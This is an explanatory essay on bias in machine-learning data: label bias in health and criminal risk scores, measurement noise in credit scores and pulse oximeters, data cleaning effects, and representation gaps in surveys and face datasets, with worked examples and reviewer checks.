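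The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and found the same fault. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer kept the features and the training method but changed the label from cost to an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that label bias is fixable, and planned with the manufacturer to put the improvements into a later version. Their evidence comes from recalculated scores, so it doesn't show whether patients got better care.

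### Rearrest as a label for reoffending

Courts that use risk scores have nothing comparable to the medical records that the hospital could check against its costs. COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe, gives American defendants a score from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing another crime. Its documentation defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". Jacobs and Wallach point out that this definition includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that don't lead to an arrest.

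In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants whom the police did not rearrest, it found that Black defendants had more often received high-risk scores than White ones. Northpointe replied that a high score meant the same probability of rearrest for both groups. Each side had a point, and an imperfect tool generally can't satisfy both standards when the groups' rearrest rates differ. But both sides checked the scores against arrests. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, note that most research on bias in these tools likewise treats arrest as an unbiased measure of offending. (The public COMPAS file also has processing errors, which are a separate problem.)

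Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 200 people in each group (20%) commit one new offence. Police record half of the offences in group A and a quarter of those in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| People with a recorded offence | 100 (10%) | 50 (5%) |
| Reoffenders whom the records count as law-abiding | 100 of 900 | 150 of 950 |

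A perfectly fitted model whose only input is group membership will predict a risk of 10% for group A and 5% for group B, although the groups behave identically.

The developer tests the model on people it has not seen. Police recorded their offences in the same way, so the test data show 10% and 5% again, and the predictions look perfect. Comparing error rates doesn't reveal the problem either, because the records wrongly list 250 reoffenders as law-abiding, and every correct warning about them counts as a false alarm.

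As with the hiring assessors' ratings, more data can't help, because the police would record the extra people's offences in the same way. The arrest file is also consistent with police recording both groups' offences equally well and group B actually offending half as often. A reviewer needs evidence from outside the file to tell which explanation is right.

### What is known about arrests

The outside evidence on drug and traffic offences is fairly consistent. Police find these offences largely by looking for them, and members of racial minorities run a higher risk of arrest. In Seattle, for instance, researchers used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. They found that police arrested Black people who did so at a higher rate than white people, because the police concentrated on certain areas. (Patrols also generate the records that justify sending more patrols.)

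Many researchers therefore prefer arrests for violent crime, because police have less discretion over them and because victims' reports of who attacked them roughly match the racial make-up of those arrested. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) compared arrest rates by race across about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Within a state, arrest rates for murder and rape were similar for Black and White offenders, but rates for robbery and assault were generally higher for White offenders.

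This is the opposite of what one would expect from the drug figures. It arose largely because police made fewer arrests in places where more of the offenders were Black. Fogliato and colleagues suggest two explanations. Police may put less effort into investigating less serious violence against Black victims, or communities with a history of over-policing may cooperate less with investigations. Their data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and they include only incidents that police knew about. A reviewer therefore can't assume that arrests overstate Black offending everywhere, or correct every arrest label by the same factor.

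The more careful label also leaves developers with less data. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes their choice between arrests for violence and arrests for any offence, which are more plentiful but less meaningful. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) instead estimate the number of unobserved offences to calculate how far the gap between crime and arrest distorts risk scores.

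Coston raises a different doubt about COMPAS. Its scores predict rearrest with an AUC of 0.70, and predict whether a defendant is under 25 with an AUC of 0.69. Age is related to offending, so the similarity doesn't prove the tool is invalid, and Coston treats the result as inconclusive. But a court using the scores to assess individual risk might want to know that they identify young defendants about as well as they identify defendants who will be rearrested.

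### When an extra feature makes a score worse

Developers tend to give a model every feature they have, expecting training to discard the useless ones. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that this can backfire when the label is faulty. Suppose two people each have one recorded offence from last year, but police record half of all offences where the first person lives and only a quarter where the second lives. The first person probably committed fewer offences, yet police are more likely to arrest that person again.

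To calculate the effect in a simple case, suppose residents of both neighbourhoods commit one offence a year on average, offences occur at random, and individual rates follow an exponential distribution, with many people well below the average and a few far above it. The table shows what to expect this year from people with one recorded offence last year.

| | Police record half | Police record a quarter |
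|---|---|---|
| Expected offences | 1.33 | 1.60 |
| Expected recorded offences | 0.67 | 0.40 |

Using neighbourhood as an input makes a model better at predicting records, but it also makes the model rank these two people in the wrong order. Without that input, the model would give them equal scores, which is closer to the truth.

Let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y′* the recorded label, *Z* the feature in question and *X* the other features. If, among people with the same *X*, *Z* is positively correlated with *Y′* but negatively with *Y*, or the reverse, the developer should leave *Z* out because the model without it will predict *Y* with a lower mean squared error. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove this for models whose predictions are linear in *Z*. When the label differs from the truth only by independent random noise, the usual advice to include more features generally holds.

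Nobody can compute the correlation with *Y* from a file that contains only *Y′*. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied 25,918 felony cases from one American county, combining real rearrest data with simulated offending. Leaving out neighbourhood improved predictions of offending when the researchers assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record. It worsened them when the researchers assumed these people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

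They could test the idea properly on health data because Obermeyer and colleagues had released an artificial dataset, modelled on their patients' records, that contained both cost and illness. They trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 features, including past costs and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. Whatever the size of the programme, the smaller model selected more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients. So a hospital with only cost as a label could have improved its selection by removing past costs from the features.

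### Choosing a label before training

A reviewer can start by asking the organisation to write down what it wants the label to measure, without mentioning any data it holds. For the care programme, this might be "patients whose health would improve most with extra nursing". Cost is two steps away from that, because it stands in for illness, and illness stands in for benefit from nursing. A label based on illness removes only the first step, since the sickest patients are not necessarily those whom nurses can help most.

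The next step is to list candidate labels, including some that the organisation would have to start collecting. A court might consider any new arrest, an arrest for violence, or a conviction. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that evaluators also use failure to appear in court as a stand-in for new crime. Failure to appear is a poor label if the court wants to measure danger to the public, because people miss hearings for reasons such as illness or a lack of transport.

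The reviewer then needs to compare each candidate label with independent evidence, separately for each group. The evidence must come from a process that doesn't share the label's likely faults. Laboratory results can serve for illness, and victim surveys for some crimes. For speeding, researchers have used mobile phone movements to estimate how fast people actually drove, and found that ticket rates still differed between neighbourhoods. One method is to hold the evidence fixed and compare the label across groups, which is how the $1,801 difference in cost was found. The reviewer can also compare the evidence across groups at the same label or score, as with the 4.8 and 3.8 chronic conditions.

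Good evidence is often too expensive to gather for everyone, but a small sample may be enough to check the labels. In the example of unrecorded offences, a trustworthy survey of 500 people from each group would find about 100 reoffenders in each. That sample is far too small to train a model on, but large enough to rule out a twofold difference in reoffending between the groups.

Finally, the organisation has to decide whether any candidate label is good enough, since even the better one usually has faults. A count of chronic conditions, for example, misses undiagnosed ones, and Ceccon and colleagues point out that poor care and barriers to access lead to underdiagnosis. The count may therefore still understate illness among Black patients, though by less than cost does.

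### If no label is perfect

One objection to strict review is that every label falls short of its construct, so the reviewer will reject them all and the organisation will return to human decisions that nobody has checked. *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) makes a related point about criminal justice, where a judge without a risk score will still read the defendant's arrest record. It calls three common responses to racial disparities, including the wholesale rejection of algorithms, "at best superficial and at worst counterproductive".

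The objection is a good argument against demanding a perfect label, but reviewers can still choose among imperfect ones. In the hospital experiment, that choice made a large difference.

An imperfect label is also more useful when someone has estimated its errors. If surveys showed that police record half of group A's offences and a quarter of group B's, an analyst could multiply the recorded rates of 10% and 5% by two and four to get 20% for both groups. This corrects the group averages but doesn't identify which individuals offended, and it depends heavily on the estimates. If police actually recorded a third of group B's offences, its true rate would be 15%, and the correction would overstate it by a third.

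I think the objection has most force where no independent evidence exists at all.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend simulating the true outcome under a wide range of plausible assumptions and checking whether the conclusions hold. With the arrest data, which model was better depended on the assumption. A developer in that position can honestly say the model predicts rearrest, but a judge who detains people because of its predictions will be acting partly on where the police patrol. If a model keeps failing its validity test, Coston advises reconsidering the choice of target and asking whether the task is suitable for prediction at all.

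## Features recorded less accurately for some groups

A lender may know exactly which past borrowers repaid but have poor records of what some of them earned or owed. This is measurement bias in the features, and accurate labels don't remove it.

### Noise and offsets

Suppose applicants from two groups all earn £2,000 a month, and the lender's records are slightly wrong. The errors could follow any of these patterns:

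- **Equal noise:** the records for both groups are typically wrong by £100, as often too high as too low.
- **Unequal noise:** the records are typically wrong by £100 for salaried staff and by £600 for people with irregular shifts, again in both directions.
- **An offset:** one group's records are £300 too low on average, because its members receive part of their pay in cash.

Unequal noise makes predictions worse for one group, rather than for everyone as equal noise does. Comparing average incomes won't reveal it because the errors cancel out. A reviewer can detect it by having the same people's incomes recorded twice. If the errors are independent, the two readings will differ by about 1.4 times the noise, which is £140 for the salaried staff and £850 for the shift workers. Repetition doesn't reveal an offset, because both readings contain it, so she needs a more trustworthy source, such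 as tax records, to detect one.

### How one rule produces unequal results

A careful lender should rely less on a noisy score. Suppose an applicant's true creditworthiness is *T* points above the group's average, and the lender sees a score of *S* = *T* + *E*, where *E* is a random error that averages zero and is unrelated to *T*. The lender wants a factor *k* that brings *kS* as close to *T* as possible. The error of this estimate is (*k* − 1)*T* + *kE*, and its average square is

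(1 − *k*)² × true variance + *k*² × noise variance.

A large *k* passes on too much of the noise, and a small *k* hides real differences between applicants. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value:

*k* = true variance ÷ (true variance + noise variance).

The denominator is the total variance of the recorded scores, including noise. The best estimate therefore shrinks each score towards the group's average, and shrinks it more when there is more noise.

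In this example, true scores in both groups have the same average and a spread (standard deviation) of 1. The noise has a spread of 0.5 in group A and 1.0 in group B, so *k* is 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8 in group A and 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 in group B. The lender accepts everyone whose estimate is at least 1.2 points above average. The table is based on normal distributions for both true scores and noise.

| | Group A | Group B |
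|---|---|---|
| Estimate for an applicant with a recorded score of 2 | 1.6 (accepted) | 1.0 (refused) |
| Recorded score needed for acceptance | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Share of applicants truly above 1.2 | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Share of applicants accepted | 9.0% | 4.5% |
| Share accepted among those truly above 1.2 | about 60% | about 25% |

The groups are equally creditworthy, and the lender's estimates are right on average for both. Yet a good applicant from group B is less than half as likely to get a loan as a good applicant from group A.

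If the lender ignored the difference in noise and accepted every recorded score of 1.5 or more, it would accept 9.0% of group A and 14.4% of group B. The accepted applicants' true scores would average 1.6 in group A but only 1.1 in group B, so a larger share of group B's borrowers would probably default, and the lender's next set of records would make the group look riskier than it is.

Noise can also help a group. If the lender accepted every applicant with an estimate above −1.2, it would accept 91.0% of group A and 95.5% of group B, because fewer members of group B would look like bad risks. Noise therefore harms good applicants most when a lender is selective. More information reduces the noise. For example, averaging four independent scores that each have a noise of 1.0 gives a score with a noise of 0.5.

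### Noise in American credit scores

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured this effect in the American mortgage market. They took 2009–2017 credit reports on 50 million anonymised consumers from the credit bureau TransUnion and linked them to property records, lender data and a marketing file. They inferred minority status from names and addresses, and classed the quarter of applicants with the lowest estimated incomes as low-income.

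Blattner and Nelson judged the risk of both rejected and approved applicants by looking at their other debts, such as credit cards and car loans. They counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind within two years. More than 90% of applicants had some other loan on file. Among approved applicants, this measure correlated strongly with mortgage default.

In one study, the credit score VantageScore 3.0 predicted default less well for disadvantaged groups. Its AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for those with higher incomes.

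The fault could have been in the model, since American law forbids scoring companies from using ethnicity, and a single formula may fit the majority best. To test this, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 mortgage applicants, with up to 219 features from the credit reports. They tried using a separate model for each group and re-weighting the data so that both groups counted equally. Neither change narrowed the gap much.

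The contents of the credit files explained more of the gap. The score had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for people with ten to fourteen, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. The score was also less informative for people with past defaults, which were more common among minority applicants. These differences in the files accounted for about half of the AUC gap. The rest was concentrated among people with no past default, and adding payday loan records did not reduce it. One possible reason is that less stable incomes make some groups' first defaults harder to predict. Blattner and Nelson's revision of 29 June 2021 repeats the finding that the noise comes mainly from the credit files and not from the model's fit.

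To estimate the effect on approvals, they modelled a lender that shrinks noisy scores as in the example above and combines them with other information, such as the applicant's debts relative to income. They also needed the default rate among applicants who only just won approval. American regulators periodically examine banks' lending in poorer areas, and banks lend more freely just before an examination. From these extra loans, they estimated that rate at 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others. Banks thus seem to have held both groups to about the same standard of risk, yet they approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than half of the others.

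Blattner and Nelson estimated that minority applicants' credit scores contained 2.2 times as much noise as other applicants' scores. Making the scores equally precise would raise the minority approval rate by 8 percentage points and close about half the gap in approval rates. Nearly half of that gain would come from creditworthy people whom lenders now reject.

But for low-income applicants, approvals would rise by only 0.8 points, partly because better scores would also identify bad risks that lenders now approve. According to the paper's abstract, equal precision could roughly halve disparities in approval for "disadvantaged groups", which is true of minority applicants but not of low-income ones. The low-income estimate is also less certain, because the bank examinations had a statistically weaker effect on lending to that group.

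The noise may also sustain itself. People who are denied loans have fewer chances to build a credit history, so their files stay thin and their later scores are noisy too.

### Can a better model compensate?

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about models. They used credit files from a panel of one million American households and combined two machine-learning methods to predict the same kind of default as a conventional credit score. Their model used only information that the law allows in credit scoring. They classed consumers as minority if more than half the residents of their postcode area were Black or Hispanic.

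| Consumers | AUC of the credit score | AUC of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-income fifth | 0.735 | 0.855 |
| Other incomes | 0.867 | 0.908 |
| Minority | 0.802 | 0.881 |
| Non-minority | 0.864 | 0.910 |

The new model was better for everyone, but it helped disadvantaged groups most. The gap by income fell from 13 points to 5, and the gap by minority status fell from 6 to 3. The new model did almost equally well on thin and thick files, whereas the conventional score did much worse on thin ones.

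The studies addressed different questions. Blattner and Nelson built models about as good as the commercial score and found that tailoring them to each group didn't help. Albanesi and Vamossy built a stronger model and tested it on consumers in general rather than mortgage applicants. Among people they could match to mortgage records, their model ranked minority borrowers about one percentile lower than the credit score did, relative to other borrowers.

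Together, I think the results show that the commercial score didn't use some of the information in thin files, and that part of the gap remains even when a model does use it. A reviewer who finds that a trial model predicts poorly for one group should therefore try a stronger model before concluding that the data is the problem. If that fails, the lender needs more information about people in that group, perhaps from alternative data.

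### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

Medical instruments can introduce an offset. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by passing light of two wavelengths through a fingertip. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* explains that haemoglobin absorbs these wavelengths differently depending on whether it carries oxygen. Skin pigment absorbs light too, and on darker skin the device may read too high, so a dangerous shortage of oxygen can go unnoticed.

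Suppose the device reads three points too high for group B and correctly for group A, and a hospital treats patients whose reading is below 92%. A patient in group B with a true level of 90% will get a reading of 93% and go untreated. A model trained on correct outcomes could learn to subtract three points for group B, but only if the data record each patient's group. Without that information, and with four patients in group A for every one in group B at a reading of 93%, the model's best estimate of the true level is 92.4%, which is still 2.4 points too high for group B and now 0.6 points too low for group A. Removing a protected characteristic from the data can therefore make an offset impossible to correct.

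Errors in the readings can also affect diagnoses. Sleep clinics often use oximeters to judge the severity of sleep apnoea. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports research from the American hospital group Mass General Brigham. In that research, oxygen-based scoring identified about 20% fewer of the breathing events visible in airflow among Black participants than among white ones. A dataset built from such diagnoses could understate how ill Black patients are.

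The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these devices. According to its *Pulse Oximeters* page, it warned patients and doctors in 2021 that skin pigmentation and other factors can affect accuracy, and it issued draft guidance on testing in January 2025. MedTech Dive reports that the draft asks manufacturers to test at least 150 people, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups. The previous guidance, from 2013, asked for ten people, at least two of them with dark skin, which is far too few to measure an offset for a whole group. The FDA also wants testers to assess skin tone both by eye against a colour scale and with an objective measurement.

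Many manufacturers did not show that they had met even the older standard. Sleep Review describes a study of the documents that the FDA publishes when it clears an oximeter for sale. Only 25% of those issued since 2016 contained any of 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour.

The new guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA listed finishing it as a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even a strict final version would not correct the readings already in hospital records. A reviewer needs to find out which devices produced those readings and, ideally, compare a sample of them with arterial blood tests, the reference standard.

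### Two wages in one month

An administrative system can produce a wrong feature from correct entries. Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people with low incomes, depends on what a claimant earns in each monthly assessment period. Danielle Johnson, a school-dinner worker, received her wages on the last banking day of each month. As the High Court (2019) set out, her employer paid her on 30 November and 29 December 2017, and both dates fell in the assessment period from 30 November to 29 December. The system therefore counted two months' wages as one month's earnings.

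This error averages out over time, because another period will contain no wage, but claimants such as Johnson can still lose money, because they may earn a certain amount in each period before their benefit falls. Suppose a claimant earns £1,000 a month, has an allowance of £200, and loses 60p of benefit for every pound she earns above it. Over two ordinary months she loses £480 a month, or £960 in total. If both wages fall in the first month, she loses 60% of £1,800, or £1,080, and nothing in the second. She is £120 worse off because she could use her allowance only once.

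Johnson and three other working single mothers challenged the calculation. They won in the High Court in 2019 and the Court of Appeal in June 2020, according to *Universal credit, earned income and monthly pay* by the Child Poverty Action Group, the charity that supported the other three women. Johnson's solicitors, Leigh Day, say the judges accepted that the ruling might affect up to 85,000 claimants.

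Regulations that took effect in November 2020 let officials move a wage to a different assessment period, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*. At first, claimants had to report the problem themselves. In a 2021 answer published by Parallel Parliament, the government said it expected to identify these cases automatically from that summer.

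Every date and amount in the payment records was correct, so checking them would not have revealed the fault, which arose when the system added up the payments by assessment period. The people affected shared a payday, which is not a protected characteristic, so a reviewer who compared only men with women or one ethnic group with another could have missed them. The reviewer would have been more likely to find the problem by looking for people whose recorded income alternated between double the usual amount and nothing, and asking why.

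### Missing values

A missing value is the extreme case of a noisy one. As noise grows, the factor *k* in the shrinkage formula approaches zero, and the best estimate approaches the group's average. Many developers do something similar when they fill blanks with the average of the whole column, but that average may fit one group much better than another.

Suppose group A has 100 people with an average income of £40,000, and group B has 100 people with an average of £20,000. Group A's records are complete, but 40 of group B's incomes are missing at random. The average of the recorded incomes is £32,500. If the developer fills the blanks with that figure, group B's average appears to be £25,000, and the 40 people all have the same income in the data. A lender that requires £30,000 will accept all of them, including many who can't afford the loan. A lender that requires £35,000 will refuse all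 of them, including any who earn £50,000.

Deleting incomplete records avoids invented values but removes more people from some groups than from others. In this example, group B's share of the data would fall from 50% to 37.5%. If the people with missing incomes differed from the rest of group B, for instance because they had irregular work, the remaining records would also misrepresent the group.

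A missing value can be informative. A blood test result may be missing because the patient seemed healthy and the doctor didn't order the test, or because the patient couldn't get to the clinic. An empty credit history may mean that someone never wanted to borrow, or that every lender refused. A developer can add a feature that marks the value as missing, and the model can learn what a missing value usually predicts. But it will treat the healthy patient and the one who couldn't reach the clinic alike. The reviewer has to ask why values are missing and whether they will be missing for the same reasons once the system is in use.

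### Automated cleaning

Companies that retrain models every night have no time to investigate missing values individually, so they use software to fill them in and correct apparent errors. *FairPrep* (2019) was an early framework for testing how these cleaning choices interact with methods meant to make models fairer. *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making* (Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of cleaning itself, and extends work they first published in 2023.

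In a study of five public datasets on income, credit and heart disease, missing values were more common in the disadvantaged group in four of the six comparisons by sex, race or age. Other apparent errors showed no consistent pattern, although the software used to detect them may have been worse at finding errors in some groups.

Guha and colleagues then trained and tested 26,400 models, comparing versions trained on cleaned and uncleaned data. To make the uncleaned data for the missing-value tests, they deleted incomplete records from the training data, so the experiment in effect compared filling in missing values with deleting the records. The table shows how often filling in the values made a statistically significant difference to the gap between groups. The last two columns compare people advantaged on two characteristics at once, such as white men, with people disadvantaged on both,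 such as Black women.

| What should be equal across groups | One characteristic: fairer | One characteristic: less fair | Two characteristics: fairer | Two characteristics: less fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of good candidates approved (equal opportunity) | 14.8% | 37.0% | 27.8% | 22.2% |
| Share of approved candidates who are good (predictive parity) | 30.6% | 22.2% | 51.9% | 5.6% |
| Selection rate | 24.1% | 36.1% | 22.2% | 38.9% |

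When groups were defined by one characteristic, filling in missing values reduced accuracy in only 13% of cases, so a developer watching accuracy alone would seldom have noticed a problem. Whether it made a model less fair depended on the fairness measure and on how the researchers defined the groups. The results support the paper's title, that cleaning *can* hurt fairness, but they don't show that deleting incomplete records is generally better.

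The evidence is stronger against correcting outliers, which are unusually high or low values. Correcting them reduced accuracy in nearly half of cases. In comparisons between groups defined by one characteristic, it worsened equal opportunity in 48.7% of cases and improved it in 3.7%.

For example, suppose 98% of people in a dataset earn about £40,000 and 2% belong to a group that earns about £20,000, with a standard deviation of £5,000 within each group. A typical member of the small group is then 3.4 standard deviations below the overall average. Under the common rule that anything beyond three is an outlier, the software would replace this person's correct income with one nearly twice as high.

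Software that looked for wrong labels and reversed them usually made the models more accurate. It also tended to improve equal opportunity but worsen predictive parity. Nobody had verified the original labels, and Guha and colleagues had no error-free version of any dataset to compare with, so they could measure how cleaning changed the models' results but not whether it made the data more accurate. They ran the whole study twice and got the same results, but no other team appears to have repeated it.

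## People missing from the data

Accurate features and labels do little for people who are missing from the records. Representation bias is a shortage of suitable records for some part of the target population, and Suresh and Guttag describe several ways it can arise. Data collected through smartphone apps leave out many older and poorer people, who are less likely to own smartphones. Records from Boston may not represent the population of Indianapolis, or that of Boston 30 years later.

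A reviewer has three things to check:

- whether each group's share of the dataset matches its share of the target population
- whether each group has enough records for a model to learn from
- whether those records cover the variety of people within the group

A proportional sample can still contain too few records of a small group. Suppose 5% of a lender's customers belong to group B, 20% of both groups default, and the lender draws 1,000 past borrowers at random. It will get about 950 people from group A and 50 from group B. The recorded default rate will usually be within 2.5 percentage points of the truth for group A, but only within 11 points for group B. Group B will also have only about ten defaulters, from whom the model must learn how income, age and occupation relate to default in that group. To get 950 records of group B from a proportional sample, the lender would need 19,000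 borrowers.

It could instead add 900 records of group B from a single branch. But if that branch is in a university town, most of the new records will be of students, and the model will still have little data on the group's pensioners.

### Why size doesn't make up for selection

People often assume that a very large dataset must be representative. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for how wrong its averages can be. Let *f* be the fraction of the population in the file, and let *R* be 1 for people in the file and 0 for everyone else. The file's average of some quantity, minus the population's average, equals the covariance of *R* with that quantity, divided by *f*. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by both spreads, and the spread of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Therefore

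error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*,

where *ρ* is the correlation between being recorded and the quantity measured, and *σ* is the quantity's spread. The formula assumes only that the recorded values are correct.

For the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation (*ρ*) of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and answering a large survey. Suppose half of all eligible voters support a candidate, and 1% of the electorate, or 2.3 million people, answer a survey. A correlation of −0.005 means 0.95% of supporters answer, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. The error is 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points, so the survey puts the candidate's support at 47.5%. A random sample of about 400 people would typically be wrong by the same amount. But an analyst who treated the 2.3 million answers as a random sample would report a margin of error of 0.06 points.

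In general, a file that records a fraction *f* of the population is about as accurate as a random sample of *f*/(1 − *f*) ÷ *ρ*² people. That sample size depends on the fraction recorded, not on the number of records. For example, if *ρ* is 0.05, an administrative file that covers 80% of a country is only about as accurate as a random sample of 1,600 people. Adding records helps mainly when the file is close to covering everyone.

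To calculate *ρ*, the reviewer needs an outside figure for comparison, because everyone in the file has an *R* of 1. The formula also concerns averages, and a model that makes individual predictions can sometimes do better. If a file has too many young people but the model uses age as a feature, its predictions for each age may still be right, unless people in the file differ from people of the same age outside it in ways the other features don't capture.

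### Surveys of vaccination

Official vaccination counts during the COVID-19 pandemic gave statisticians a rare chance to measure this error. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with the official share of American adults who had received a first dose.

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Error in mid-May 2021 |
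|---|---|---|
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | 4.2 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | 14 points |
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 per week | 17 points |

In April, a week of the Facebook survey was as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people. The smallest survey recruited people by post from a list of addresses, and gave tablets and internet access to those who had none.

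Survey organisations try to correct such errors by giving more weight to under-represented groups. The Facebook survey weighted its answers by age and gender but not by education, so people with no more than a high-school education made up 21% of its weighted sample, compared with 39% of adults. The Census survey did weight by education and ethnicity, and matched the population on both, but its estimate was still 14 points too high. Vaccinated people were presumably more likely to answer than unvaccinated people of the same education and ethnicity. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a dataset matching the census is representative in other respects.

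Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues repeated the test in India in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2024). The Facebook survey, with about 25,000 responses a week, was wrong by 37 percentage points on average, making it as accurate as a random sample of two people. A telephone survey of 2,700 people, designed to represent the population, was still wrong by 14 points. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 29 of 34 surveys in Germany differed significantly from the official vaccination rate.

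These figures concern only the overall rate. Yang and colleagues found that the Facebook data were more useful for estimating changes over time and differences between women and men. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, argues that no single number can show whether a survey is suitable for every purpose. Training data may likewise be good enough for one model but not for another.

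### Faces

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known study of gaps in image data, examined two sets of photographs that researchers used to test face-analysis software. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark intended to be geographically diverse, 79.6% of people had lighter skin, and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. In the other set, Adience, the figures were 86.2% and 7.4%.

Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They used it to test three commercial programs that guess a person's gender. The table shows the error rates.

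| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

An unbalanced test set can hide such differences. IBM's program had an overall error rate of 12.1% on the new benchmark. If the benchmark had matched IJB-A's mix of people and each group's error rate had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been about 5%.

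The programs tested in *Gender Shades* may have been trained on too few darker-skinned women. The paper is often cited as proof of this, but the companies had not disclosed their training data, and the two older sets were test sets. Differences in picture quality between countries don't seem to explain the pattern, since it was the same among the South African portraits alone. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) changed only the skin tone of faces and found little effect on the results. Other features that tend to accompany skin type are a more likely cause. A developer who balanced a training set by skin tone alone could therefore leave out variety in those features.

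All three companies released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, according to *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019). The same paper reports much higher error rates for this group at two companies that were not in the first test, with 31.4% at Amazon and 22.5% at Kairos. IBM later stopped producing face-analysis software, and Microsoft announced that it would retire its gender classifier, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. The error rates in the table are therefore out of date, although *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) notes that later studies found similar gaps in face recognition and age estimation.

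### Places

Researchers trained many early image-recognition models on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million labelled photographs. About 45% of the pictures came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. *No Classification without Representation* (2017) tested models trained on ImageNet and on a similar set, Open Images. One model recognised bridegrooms less consistently in pictures from Ethiopia and Pakistan than in pictures from the United States and Australia. The paper puts little blame on the people who built these sets, because they designed them for specific purposes and the problems began when others used them for new ones.

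Researchers have since built datasets with wider coverage, such as Dollar Street, which shows household objects from homes at many income levels. But *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) finds that many of these datasets still use Western categories or contain wrong labels, so adding pictures from more countries can introduce measurement bias. Newer models also haven't closed the accuracy gap between income levels. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports that its model narrowed the gap on Dollar Street only slightly compared with its predecessor.

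### A dataset built to find the gaps

In November 2025, Sony AI released FHIBE, a more ambitious set of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*). The people agreed to this use of their pictures, were paid for them, and reported their own ancestry, age and pronouns. FHIBE is meant for testing models rather than training them. It doesn't mirror the world's population, since 44.7% of its images come from Africa and only 4.4% from Europe. This imbalance is sensible because a test set needs enough pictures of the groups that other sets leave out.

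Xiang and colleagues tested models on eight tasks, such as finding faces and checking whether two pictures show the same person. The models more often did best on people who were young, had lighter skin or were of Asian ancestry, and worst on people who were older, had darker skin or were of African ancestry. There were many exceptions. While one face detector did worst on a group of men of African ancestry, another did best on a group of women of African ancestry and worst on a group of men of European ancestry.

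Detailed annotations also helped explain why results can differ between datasets. Models that find people in pictures did better on people with darker skin in FHIBE, but better on people with lighter skin in an older dataset called FACET. For one of these models, the difference between skin tones in FHIBE was no longer significant among pictures that showed most of the body. A reviewer with only skin-tone labels might have attributed an effect of pose to skin tone.

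### How reviewers check coverage

Reviewers first need to choose a reference population. For a lender, that population is the people who will apply for its loans, and they may differ from the general public. If group B makes up 20% of local adults but 10% of both applicants and records, the records match the current applicants. But if the lender plans to advertise more widely, its applicants may come to resemble the local population, and the records would then no longer match them.

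The reviewer should next compare the records with a census, a register or a good survey, at each stage of data collection where possible. In India, women made up 48% of adults, 24% of active Facebook users and 16% of the people who answered the vaccination survey. Most of the drop in women's share therefore happened before anyone saw the survey, and sending more reminders to Facebook users wouldn't have reversed it. Reference figures have faults too. The latest Indian census available for this comparison, for example, was ten years old.

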